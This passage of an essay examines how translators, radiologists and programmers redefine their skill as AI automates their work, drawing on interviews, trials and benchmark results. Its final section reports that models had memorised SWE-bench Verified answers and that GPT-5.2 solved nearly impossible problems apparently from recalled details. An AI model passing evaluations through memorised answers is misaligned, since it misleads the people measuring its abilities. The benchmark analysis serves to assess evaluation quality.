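Sakamoto wanted to know why so many translators disliked post-editing. She used a 2016 focus group of sixteen project managers from fifteen British companies, the companies' websites, and two manuals for training post-editors. The managers expected post-editing to spread but feared losing their best freelancers, who would find it boring and badly paid. One manager described a "normal translator" as someone paid to "complete a document from beginning to the end to a high level". The manuals described a much narrower job. One set a limit of two seconds for looking at the machine's version of a segment, and both warned against correcting too much. This closely resembles the separation of planning from doing that Braverman saw in factories and offices.

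Sakamoto explains the resistance with the sociology of Pierre Bourdieu. Project managers valued translators for knowledge acquired over years, whereas companies valued post-editors for saving money. Translators who become post-editors keep their old expectations, and the mismatch produces anxiety and resentment. If this explanation is right, higher pay for post-editing would reduce the resistance. Sakamoto discusses a proposal to pay more per hour for post-editing than for ordinary translation, though she knew of no company that had done so. Her evidence is limited because she relied on what managers said about translators, only one of the sixteen managers reported that their company offered post-editing, and she had no figures on pay.

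Olohan reports a larger survey of 8,794 translators, in which 89 per cent preferred translating, 8 per cent editing a human translation and 3 per cent editing a machine's. Only 7 per cent lacked confidence in trying new language technology, so a simple fear of technology is unlikely to explain these preferences. The low preference for editing even human translations suggests that many translators dislike editing, whether a person or a machine wrote the draft.

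In post-editing, the three senses of skill have moved in different directions. The standards require nearly the same abilities as before, and some translators find the job harder, but clients and agencies respect it less and pay less for it.

### Translators' accounts of their work with generative AI

Generative AI has led translators to describe their skill in new terms. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (Mao and Zheng, 2025) draws on interviews with 41 translators, 39 Chinese and two British, and survey answers from 268 others who used these tools. Among the interviewees, 63.4 per cent reported little change to their professional identity, 24.3 per cent felt it eroding, and 12.2 per cent thought translators should redefine themselves around skill with AI. More than half were working on abilities they considered distinctively human, such as cultural insight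 and subject knowledge. Others recast themselves as project managers, AI engineers or specialists in creative adaptation. Some called themselves "gatekeepers" or "word surgeons", while novices more often felt pushed aside and used terms like "word babysitters".

In the survey, people who knew more about generative AI were less dissatisfied with their jobs. But the statistical model explained only 8.5 per cent of the variation in dissatisfaction and 1.6 per cent of the variation in perceived loss of status. Mao and Zheng also excluded 84 respondents who did not use generative AI, so the sample probably underrepresents the people with the strongest objections.

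For *You Sneak the Human Back in*, Giustini, Muszyński and Pulignano (2026) interviewed 110 professionally trained translators across Europe. They found that automatic translation pushes creative work towards speed and efficiency, but translators regain some control. Some work closely with clients to adapt a text to its setting, and others treat the machine as a partner in drafting. Translators also use post-editing, which many people dismiss as "scum work", as a chance to interpret the text, and they develop shared strategies in professional communities.

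Both studies are good evidence of what translators now see as their value. But neither compared translations, so they can't show that machines lack the qualities translators claim. Mao and Zheng nevertheless treat their interviewees' descriptions of themselves as a "tacit rebuttal" of the idea that AI can replace professionals. Evaluating that idea requires testing the translations themselves, and researchers had already argued in 2018 about how to do this.

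### The 2018 claim of human parity

In March 2018, less than a year after ISO had stated that no system equalled human translators, a Microsoft team announced that its system had done so for news translated from Chinese into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for machine and human translations of the same test set. Bilingual crowd workers saw one source sentence with one translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning.

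The work was careful by the field's standards. The team used texts from the 2017 edition of WMT, a yearly contest for translation systems, and followed the contest's rating method. The system's developers never saw the human translations used for comparison. Hassan and colleagues did not extend their claim to other languages or kinds of text. They expected hostility because earlier announcements of this sort had proved too optimistic. They also released their data, which let others check the result.

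Two groups published re-evaluations that August. Toral and colleagues, in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), asked a native speaker of each language to examine Microsoft's dataset and found problems with it. They also stressed that raters should be expert translators and questioned the choice of source texts. Some of the Chinese articles in the test set had been translated from English, so the machine was translating them back into their original language, which is a poor test of how well it translates articles written in Chinese.

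In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) kept only articles originally written in Chinese and changed the raters, the question and the unit of text. They hired eight professional translators who averaged almost fourteen years' experience. Each rater saw Microsoft's translation beside the professional one and chose the better one or declared a tie. Four raters compared how well the versions conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. The other four compared the quality of the English without seeing the Chinese. Both groups rated single sentences in random order as well as whole articles.

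| What the raters compared | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine's version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

Only the difference in the first row is small enough to be due to chance. When professional translators judged meaning, which is what Microsoft had measured, they could not tell the machine's translation from a person's one sentence at a time, but they preferred the person's once they read the whole article.

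The articles suggest why. A six-sentence story about a new phone app used the same Chinese name for it throughout. The human translator always rendered the name as "WeChat Move the Car", but the machine called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep names consistent, and a rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice that the name has changed.

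Läubli and colleagues began by assuming that human translation was still better, but their results count against the suspicion that researchers kept changing the test until the human won. In the first row of their results, they kept Microsoft's unit, the single sentence, but used professional raters and asked a new question, and human and machine translation still tied. Human translation came out ahead only when raters judged whole articles.

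Rating whole articles also made sense regardless of who would win, because clients buy and read articles, and human translators use the surrounding text when they work. Researchers had rated isolated sentences because this was cheaper and because the competing systems all ignored context. A Google team had already noticed in 2016 that its raters did not always fully understand such sentences. A machine could also pass the new test. Läubli and colleagues expected that systems able to use the whole document might narrow the gap, and they proposed using Microsoft's data to develop better tests.

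Their study was small, covering one system and one language pair, and the raters agreed only weakly. Läubli and colleagues also suggest that most of the raters who compared meanings may have been too lenient toward the machine's literal style because they were native Chinese speakers. They did not accuse Microsoft of a mistake, since they had asked a different question. The criticism applies mainly to the word "parity". Microsoft's definition required only that raters fail to detect a difference, which is easy with an insensitive test, but many readers would take "parity" to mean that the machine and human translations were equally good.

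After the 2019 contest, claims of parity and even superhuman performance revived the argument and led to another re-evaluation, *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020). *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) set out common rules for such comparisons.

### Machine quality in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 finding is now a poor guide to what machines can do, because a large language model can read an entire article before translating it. This removes the cause of the inconsistent app names. Mao and Zheng found that consistency was one of the qualities that drew translators to generative AI, and about half of the interviewees with post-editing experience found its drafts easier to revise than those of older systems. Microsoft relied on a measurement that was not sensitive enough, and people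 who still cite the 2018 result to show that machines cannot handle a whole document make a similar mistake by relying on one that is out of date.

Mao and Zheng, in a review of recent research, report "human-comparable performance in non-literary translation tasks". They also list weaknesses in literary expression, cultural references, specialised terms and languages with little training data, along with invented content and errors hidden by fluent prose. The studies they cite for these weaknesses date from 2023 to 2025 and tested models that have since been replaced, so some of the weaknesses have probably shrunk. ISO's 2017 statement no longer holds for ordinary, non-literary texts in widely used languages. The case for a lasting human advantage is stronger in literature, though much of the evidence comes from older models and translators' own judgement.

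Some buyers already automate more than the first draft. One game localisation manager in Mao and Zheng's study runs a pipeline in which generative AI drafts, reviews and revises the translation, and a large internet company closed its translation department in favour of automation. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping the human check because they are increasingly satisfied with raw machine output. Their satisfaction is weaker evidence of quality than a blind comparison, since a buyer who cannot read the target language will miss many errors.

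### Translators' jobs and pay

Around 2010, as Google Translate became popular, growth in the number of translators and interpreters in the United States almost stopped, and their pay began to fall relative to the average. According to a Financial Times analysis, their share of all employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their typical wages are consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. These figures exclude freelancers. According to a separate Oxford Internet Institute index of online freelance work, the number of new translation projects on the main marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

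Evidence from other countries is less complete but points in the same direction. About half of Mao and Zheng's interviewees reported lower rates, tighter deadlines or less work. In Britain, *Love's Labour's Found?* (Penet, Walker and Lambert, 2026) found that the quality of freelance translators' jobs was "being seriously eroded" and that many of them might soon reach a tipping point.

These trends show that clients are buying less human translation and paying less for it, but they are much weaker evidence of how well machines translate. The American slowdown began years before anyone seriously claimed that machines matched professionals, when free online translation was plainly worse, so clients must have been willing to accept worse work that cost almost nothing. The fact that humans still do some of the work doesn't prove that machines can't do it, either. Confidentiality was the most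 common reason Mao and Zheng's respondents gave for not using generative AI, and a law firm may keep its translators for that reason however good the machines become.

Falling pay can also distort later comparisons between people and machines. The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators refuse post-editing and that less skilled people replace those who leave. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues found that some human reference translations were very poor, partly because crowd workers often started from a machine translation. If the human baseline, the measured performance researchers compare a machine with, comes from hurried and underpaid workers, a machine can reach parity without improving.

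## Radiology: a job is redefined as more than its automated task

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, have so far avoided the fall in pay and demand that translators suffered. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

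Hospitals kept training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015, although consumer prices had risen by about a third. Europe has too few radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which announced the results of a Swedish trial in 2026, describes breast radiology as a speciality in short supply.

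Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His original remark combined a forecast about AI's ability with career advice. The advice followed from the forecast only if reading scans was nearly the whole job, and radiologists focused their reply on this point.

### "This is what being a radiologist means"

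Health Imaging's *'Simply not replicable'* reports an editorial by Richard Gunderman and Aish Thamba of Indiana University, who wrote that Hinton had overestimated how quickly software would overtake physicians and "may not have understood the full scope of contributions radiologists make". Other radiologists thought the profession had yet to achieve this wider role. An article in HealthManagement (2020) urged them to join the clinical process "personally and dependably", though it said established radiologists might dislike this because their temperament had drawn them to a job that mainly involved reading images. As a warning, it cited the town criers of the eighteenth century, who lost their value when the telegraph arrived.

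Lombi and Rossero (2024), in *How artificial intelligence is reshaping the autonomy and boundary work of radiologists*, examined this reply. They interviewed twelve Italian radiologists online between July and December 2021, for about an hour each, and coded the transcripts by theme. Almost none of the twelve expected AI to replace them soon or to limit their freedom to decide. They worried more that other doctors would use AI to take over their work. One had warned a clinician not to be a "DIY-radiologist" who interprets the images without the radiologist's report, and the interviewees feared that AI would encourage more clinicians to try.

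Lombi and Rossero found that the radiologists defended their territory in two ways. One was to stress their expertise beyond interpreting images. The radiologist who complained about amateurs said the job was to make diagnoses from what appears on a monitor, not to describe it, and that "this is what being a radiologist means". Another gave the example of a patient who had lung surgery ten years ago. The X-ray is normal for that patient, but the software will classify it as diseased because it has no record of the operation. This is a claim about ability, so researchers can test it. It is a fair criticism of software that receives only the image, but it would not apply to a system that also receives the patient's records.

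Several interviewees hoped that AI would give them more time with patients. One said a standing problem with radiologists was that "they are always away from the patients". So this part of the new account partly described work they hoped to do, although Lombi and Rossero also cite a European Society of Radiology report that most radiologists regularly meet patients face to face.

The other defence was to claim expertise in using AI. Interviewees expected this skill to raise their prestige and set them apart from other clinicians and from radiologists who did not use the technology. One said that working in a centre with such tools "can only be a boast". The two defences are in tension, because expertise beyond the image matters most where the software is limited, while expertise in using AI brings prestige only if the software is good. If the software becomes so good that any doctor can use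 it safely, skill in using it will no longer distinguish radiologists.

These interviews show how some radiologists argued, but they are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Eleven of the twelve interviewees were men, all worked in departments that were testing or using AI, and the researchers had looked for interviewees among experts on AI in radiology. Most of the software was still under trial, so the interviewees were largely making predictions. *Me, my work and AI* (Perez, Conway and colleagues, 2024) drew on a larger set of 54 interviews with radiologists, technologists, managers, hospital directors and engineers, and also found people developing strategies to redefine their professional identity after AI arrived.

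### Disagreement within the profession

*Nothing new under the sun* (Avnoon and Oliver, 2023), a study of radiology's academic publications, identifies four attitudes toward AI that the profession holds at the same time. Radiologists accept AI when they work with its developers while preserving the core values of their field, and they subordinate it when they treat it as one more technology under their authority. They reject it when they attack its capabilities and legitimacy, and they surrender to it when they propose to assimilate radiology into the field of AI.

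It would be strange for a profession to merge with a technology it considers incapable. The inconsistency resembles that of John Tyndall, who described science differently to clergymen and to engineers. But a profession's literature has many authors, and radiologists may sincerely disagree. The mix of views would be more suspicious if the same people belittled the software when discussing their jobs and praised it when applying for research money.

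*The AI of the Beholder* (Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta, 2024) shows how opinions vary with a person's position. The researchers interviewed 40 people who worked in radiology in England's National Health Service (NHS) or for its professional bodies, many of them connected with breast screening. Sixteen treated patients, eight managed units, and sixteen, whom the researchers called leaders, were academics or officers of professional associations. Two of the researchers also observed meetings, and the team collected documents.

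People who treated patients tended to see AI as an antagonist. They thought it would lead to more women being recalled for further tests and cause needless anxiety. Some found its prompts stressful because they would have to keep deciding whether to ignore them. One said that when software points to an area a reader has missed, "it's in control of you". They also asked who would be responsible for a mistake. At present two people read each mammogram and refer disagreements to arbitration, and nobody could say how this would work if one reader were a machine.

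Managers mostly regarded AI as a way to improve the whole service. They were short of staff and wanted software to take over part of the reading, so that people could do work that machines could not. They also wanted it for booking appointments and quality control. But one manager doubted that an algorithm could acquire the instinct that comes from years of practice. Leaders saw AI as an opportunity to change training and expand the profession's scope. One leader expected radiology to become "a data-driven specialty rather than just an image-driven specialty".

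All three groups were discussing the same technology, so their disagreement cannot come only from differences in what AI can do. Scarbrough and colleagues attribute it to whether each group serves patients, the organisation or the profession. The groups can still be sincere, since a manager with unfilled posts and a reader who must explain a missed cancer to a patient face different consequences, and both are right to consider them. But the groups' opinions are poor evidence about the software's accuracy, which researchers have measured directly.

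### Accuracy with and without a radiologist

The full results of a major Swedish trial of AI in breast screening appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 (Gommers, Hernström et al., *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

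The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table also gives sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, and specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared. The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, as summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

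| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity improved by more than chance would easily explain, but not for cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI support raised their rate by more than 20 per cent, and the data ruled out an increase larger than 18 per cent. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

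These results support radiologists who want to use AI and count against those who dismissed its abilities. They do not show that software can work alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023), a Danish study, addressed that question by comparing software with the first of the two radiologists who had read each of 249,402 screenings between 2014 and 2018. When the researchers set the software's threshold to match the first readers' specificity, its other accuracy measures were comparable to theirs.

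The software and the radiologists did not find the same cancers. At that threshold, the software flagged 1,156 of the cancers that screening had caught, compared with 1,252 for the first readers. It also flagged 117 of the cancers that screening had missed, compared with 39 for the first readers. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because the cancers that count as caught are the ones they and their colleagues found at the time. Such differences are a reason to expect a person and a machine together to find more cancers than either would alone.

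Screening is a narrow task in which nearly all the images are normal. Radiologists have also written tests of difficult diagnosis for general-purpose models. On *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of fifty hard cases from 2025, qualified radiologists scored 83 per cent, trainees 45 per cent and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30 per cent. Within a few months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 per cent, higher than the trainees. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models compare with radiologists.

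Researchers can also test the claim that radiologists have a special skill in using AI. For *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch observed and interviewed 14 radiologists and radiographers (the staff who take the images) at two Danish hospitals in 2022 and 2023. They concluded that these professionals were developing a new expertise in judging when to trust, question or override the software. Observation can show that people make these judgements, but it is less able to show how often they are right.

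*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that radiologists found fewer cancers when they used AI. They read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and found 307 of the 379 cancers without AI but 284 with it. The software helped them find 16 cancers they had missed without it, but they also missed 39 they had found unaided. With AI they raised fewer false alarms, correctly clearing 86 per cent of the healthy women instead of 67 per cent. Cancer is far rarer in real screening, where readers behave differently, so the size of these effects may not carry over. The Swedish trial, which found a gain in sensitivity under normal conditions, is better evidence about screening as a whole.

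Sánchez describes a similar difficulty outside radiology, in a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. The model is now old, but the trial shows that giving doctors accurate software is not enough to make them accurate.

### Why radiologists' jobs say little about the software

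Health Imaging's headline for its report on the editorial called radiologists "superior to AI". People often support this conclusion by pointing out that radiologists still have jobs. That does not show that software cannot read scans, because hospitals have several other reasons to employ radiologists.

One reason is liability. A radiologist in Lombi and Rossero's study said that whoever signs a report answers for it to patients, lawyers and judges and can never use the excuse "But, the computer told me". Sánchez notes that an identified, licensed clinician is responsible for an unassisted decision, whereas responsibility for software is spread among its developers, the hospital and the users. A hospital that replaced the radiologist with software, however accurate, would have to settle who is responsible for its errors.

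Regulation has a similar effect. Software needs approval before hospitals can use it, and Galsgaard and Buch report that only two AI systems were in full use in Danish diagnostic radiology in 2022 and 2023. Many screening programmes also require two independent radiologists to read each mammogram, which creates demand for radiologists whether or not a machine could do the reading. But regulators sometimes accept a machine working alone. Sánchez describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that met the American regulator's targets in a trial of 900 people, with no specialist checking its readings.

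Payment rules can also favour radiologists over software. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays the professional fee for a scan when a physician interprets it and writes a report. A hospital that let software do this alone would save the radiologist's time but could lose the fee.

Demand for scans is also growing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that recent guidelines also recommend breast screening for women in their late forties and early seventies, and predicts that this will add work to programmes that already lack radiologists. A service with a backlog can use software that removes 44 per cent of the reading and still keep all its staff.

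Finally, radiologists also perform biopsies, meet patients and discuss cases with colleagues. The profession itself has made this point in reply to Hinton, and it is a largely correct description of the job. These duties mean that a hospital with excellent software would still need some radiologists, though perhaps fewer than it has now, but they are not evidence that software reads scans badly.

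It would be equally wrong to conclude from software's good performance on mammograms that hospitals no longer need radiologists, which is roughly the mistake in Hinton's career advice. Radiologists' employment would be better evidence of the software's ability where the law allowed it to work unassisted, insurers paid for it and staff were plentiful. If hospitals there still preferred to pay radiologists just to read scans, the software would probably be worse in some way that mattered to them. Some hospitals already use software to speed up a decision. At one of Galsgaard and Buch's sites, it graded X-rays for arthritis of the knee within 25 seconds. If it found none, staff booked the patient for a more detailed scan within two hours. Before the software was introduced, patients had often waited a long time for someone to read the X-ray.

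### Whether doctors lose skill

Some front-line staff told Scarbrough and colleagues in interviews that they feared deskilling. The most discussed measurements of deskilling come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist searches live video of the bowel for growths that could become cancer. The task resembles reading scans, and the software similarly marks suspicious spots on the screen.

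*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The clinics switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

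A drop of a fifth in a few months is alarming, but the study's design does not justify Scientific American's statement that performance fell significantly "whenever the system was unavailable". On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics filled the free time with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and their patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

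In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI had weakened the doctors' unaided work, and that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already weakened. A change in patients or workload could also have lowered the second period's detection rates, both with and without the software.

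The newest evidence points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres wide.

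| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

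Pedersen and colleagues explain the conflict mainly by timing. The Polish doctors were working without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The researchers suggest that doctors may pay less attention while they regularly use AI and recover afterwards, so deskilling may be temporary. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, co-wrote both this explanation and the Polish warning.

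The Norwegian results are fairly strong evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp after having access to AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, and the studies counted different growths. However, the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some may have been averse to using it, which would make those doctors unlikely to become dependent on it.

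The evidence about the inexperienced doctors is weaker. Some did very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14. By then they had also been practising for about 17 months longer on average and should have improved with experience alone, so a stable score could hide some loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) has the same problem. It followed a single centre for three years, with software in half of the rooms. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline, but this is hard to interpret because doctors ordinarily improve over that time.

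Deskilling matters especially for a profession that describes itself as the supervisor of AI, because a supervisor has to notice what the software misses. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected AI support. NHS readers must see 5,000 mammograms a year to keep up their skills, and one reader in the NHS study asked, if a machine takes half of them, "where are we going to get the other 2500 from?"

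## Programming: skill moves to a higher level of the work

Programmers have usually responded to automation by moving up a level, whereas radiologists pointed to the work around the scan. Once a machine can produce one kind of code, programmers write something more abstract for the machine to turn into that code, and call this programming. The pattern began in the 1950s with compilers, which translate readable code into instructions a computer executes. People then called such systems "automatic programming".

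### FORTRAN and the "priesthood"

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote machine instructions directly or in assembly language, a thin shorthand for them. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN language and its compiler, called this work "a complex, creative art" in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981). The work consisted largely of coping with tiny, awkward machines. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus described an IBM calculator that could store 150 words and read its instructions from loops of paper tape. During one long calculation an error kept appearing and disappearing because someone had glued a tape into a Möbius strip, so the machine read every number backwards on alternate passes.

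Backus recalled that many programmers came to see themselves as "a priesthood guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". They welcomed aids that took away clerical drudgery but derided plans to let outsiders program, a form of boundary work. In 1954 two other researchers reported that many professional users "strongly opposed the use of decimal numbers" because they thought the uninitiated should not be instructing machines.

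Backus had been selling the priests a product, though, and he described his own impressions as "definitely biased". He also discovered that he had been telling the wrong story about FORTRAN's origins for years. His main example of the priesthood's resistance is doubtful too. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had a compiler for algebraic formulas running at MIT by January 1954, and Backus blamed the priests for its neglect. But the compiler made programs run about ten times slower, and Laning himself co-wrote a 1954 conference article that devoted fewer than three of its 28 pages to the compiler.

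Programmers had good evidence to think that nobody could automate efficient programming. The early automatic systems slowed computers by a factor of five or ten, when computer time was very expensive. Enthusiasts had also advertised systems as having almost human understanding, but these turned out to do clerical tasks, and to do them clumsily. When Backus and two colleagues described their plans to IBM's customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most listeners did not believe them.

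The FORTRAN team accepted the sceptics' standard and expected that customers would probably reject the compiler if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. IBM's new 704 computer made that standard harder to meet. Earlier machines spent most of their time on slow routines for arithmetic with fractions, so inefficient code elsewhere in a program was less noticeable. The 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, which made the inefficiency easier to see. The team therefore treated language design as a simple preliminary and concentrated on making the compiler's output efficient.

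Backus's team promised the FORTRAN compiler within about six months, but it took them more than two years, until April 1957. Its output surprised even them, because it rearranged calculations in ways they would not have thought of as programmers. Backus reported in *Automatic Programming* (1958) that its programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones. One company that kept careful records found that a working instruction cost about a quarter as much to produce with FORTRAN. By 1958 about sixty computer centres had FORTRAN, and it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for their computers.

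The sceptics had set a standard before the machine existed. The machine met that standard, and most of them adopted the machine within eighteen months. Their standard was also the right one for the purpose, since customers paid for every minute of computing. Many commentators responded less well to Deep Blue, deciding after the match that chess had never required thought.

### Writing FORTRAN becomes programming

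FORTRAN's designers said in a 1954 report that it would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a prediction Backus later called hopelessly optimistic. Instead, coding came to mean writing FORTRAN. One FORTRAN statement produced about seven machine instructions on average, but a person still had to work out the procedure, state it exactly and find the mistakes. The first version of the compiler gave little help with finding them.

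Automation changed the skill of programming and lowered its standing, but the programmer's job survived. The FORTRAN team had wanted engineers and scientists to be able to write programs themselves, without a specialist. Looking back in the 1970s, Backus wrote that a programmer now often worked under superiors who knew how long a program should take, and that "his work is no longer regarded as a mysterious art". He also thought the new skill was still too close to the machine. He complained that languages like FORTRAN kept people busy with memory addresses and single numbers when they should have been thinking about the result as a whole.

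Backus discussed the compiler at a 1958 conference on the mechanisation of thought. He proposed saying that a machine was thinking if its information processing led to behaviour that we would call thinking in a person, and he suggested that devising an efficient program for a complex task might qualify. Compilers soon stopped looking intelligent, and hardly anyone today would count one as AI. The computer scientist David Parnas (1985) described the AI effect as a "sliding meaning" of the term "AI", using arithmetic as his example.

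In the same article, Parnas argued that the software for a proposed American missile defence could never be trustworthy. Some people hoped that automatic programming would solve the problem, but Parnas pointed out that the phrase had already had several meanings. In a 1940s paper, it meant what we now call an assembler, a program that punched holes in paper tape when a person typed a short code. Later it meant compilers for FORTRAN and similar languages. He concluded that it had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

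People now often apply this idea to AI that writes code, and call English the newest programming language. The comparison only partly holds, because Parnas argued that writing text for a computer is programming on the condition that the text describes an algorithm. He believed that a computer given only a description of the desired result would usually produce a hopelessly inefficient program. A FORTRAN programmer had to work out the procedure before the compiler could translate it. Someone who gives a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs code by itself) a two-line bug report leaves the agent to work out the procedure too, which is more than a move to a higher-level language.

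Another of Parnas's arguments has held up better. He had spent years on a US Navy project to rewrite a real program using the methods academics recommended, and he found that writing precise requirements was much easier than deciding what they should be. People often do not know what they want until they can try a working system. They also make mistakes when they describe results, just as they do when they write algorithms. Engineers who now say their skill lies in specifying the work can cite his account of why this is hard, written forty years before the current tools.

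### Coding and engineering

The move to a higher level now takes the form of a contrast between coding, which means producing code that works, and engineering, which means deciding what to build and judging whether the result will last. Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, relies heavily on this contrast. In June 2026, Lu, Pan and colleagues wrote in the company's *Introducing FrontierCode* that "correctness is now table stakes" and that the question had become whether models could write good code. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) acknowledged that AI had made software engineers dramatically more productive, but called engineering by agents "far from solved". It reported that models misjudged what users wanted, broke unstated constraints and missed the long-term consequences of changes, so people had to step in.

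The contrast is real. A program that works today can still be hard for other people to understand and hard to change next year, and programmers complained about such code long before machines wrote it. But the contrast also flatters the people who draw it, because a programmer who no longer writes code can say that writing was the lesser part of the job, as mathematicians said of arithmetic. Tomer Nosrati, who leads the open-source project Celery and helped to build Cognition's test, praised it because it "grades like a tech lead". Such remarks show which judgements some respected programmers value, but they are not evidence about how the profession as a whole sees itself or whether models lack those judgements.

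Researchers can test whether a model lacks these higher-level skills, and tests of programming ability have changed in the same way as programmers' descriptions of their own work. Earlier tests checked whether code worked, while the newest check whether an experienced programmer would accept it.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bugs from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and has to produce a fix. Two sets of tests that the model never sees then run automatically. One set fails on the old code and passes if the bug is gone, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company found in 2024 that some of the tasks were unfair. It had three software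 engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. This revision made the benchmark easier to pass, which was justified because the tests for some of the discarded problems had rejected correct work.

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent, only six points higher than half a year before. The benchmark looked saturated, with scores too high to separate the best systems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an older model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one rejected correct fixes unless they included a function named "get_annotation". Other tests checked for fixes to faults that the description had left out.

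Those flawed problems make up at least 16 per cent of the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier been confident that the proportion was between 5 and 10 per cent. Its page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". If every flawed problem had been impossible, the highest honest score would have been about 84 per cent, and the best models were already close to that.

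OpenAI also objected that models had been trained on the answers. It had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce human-written fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word for at least some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced an option that the tests required but the problem description did not ask for.

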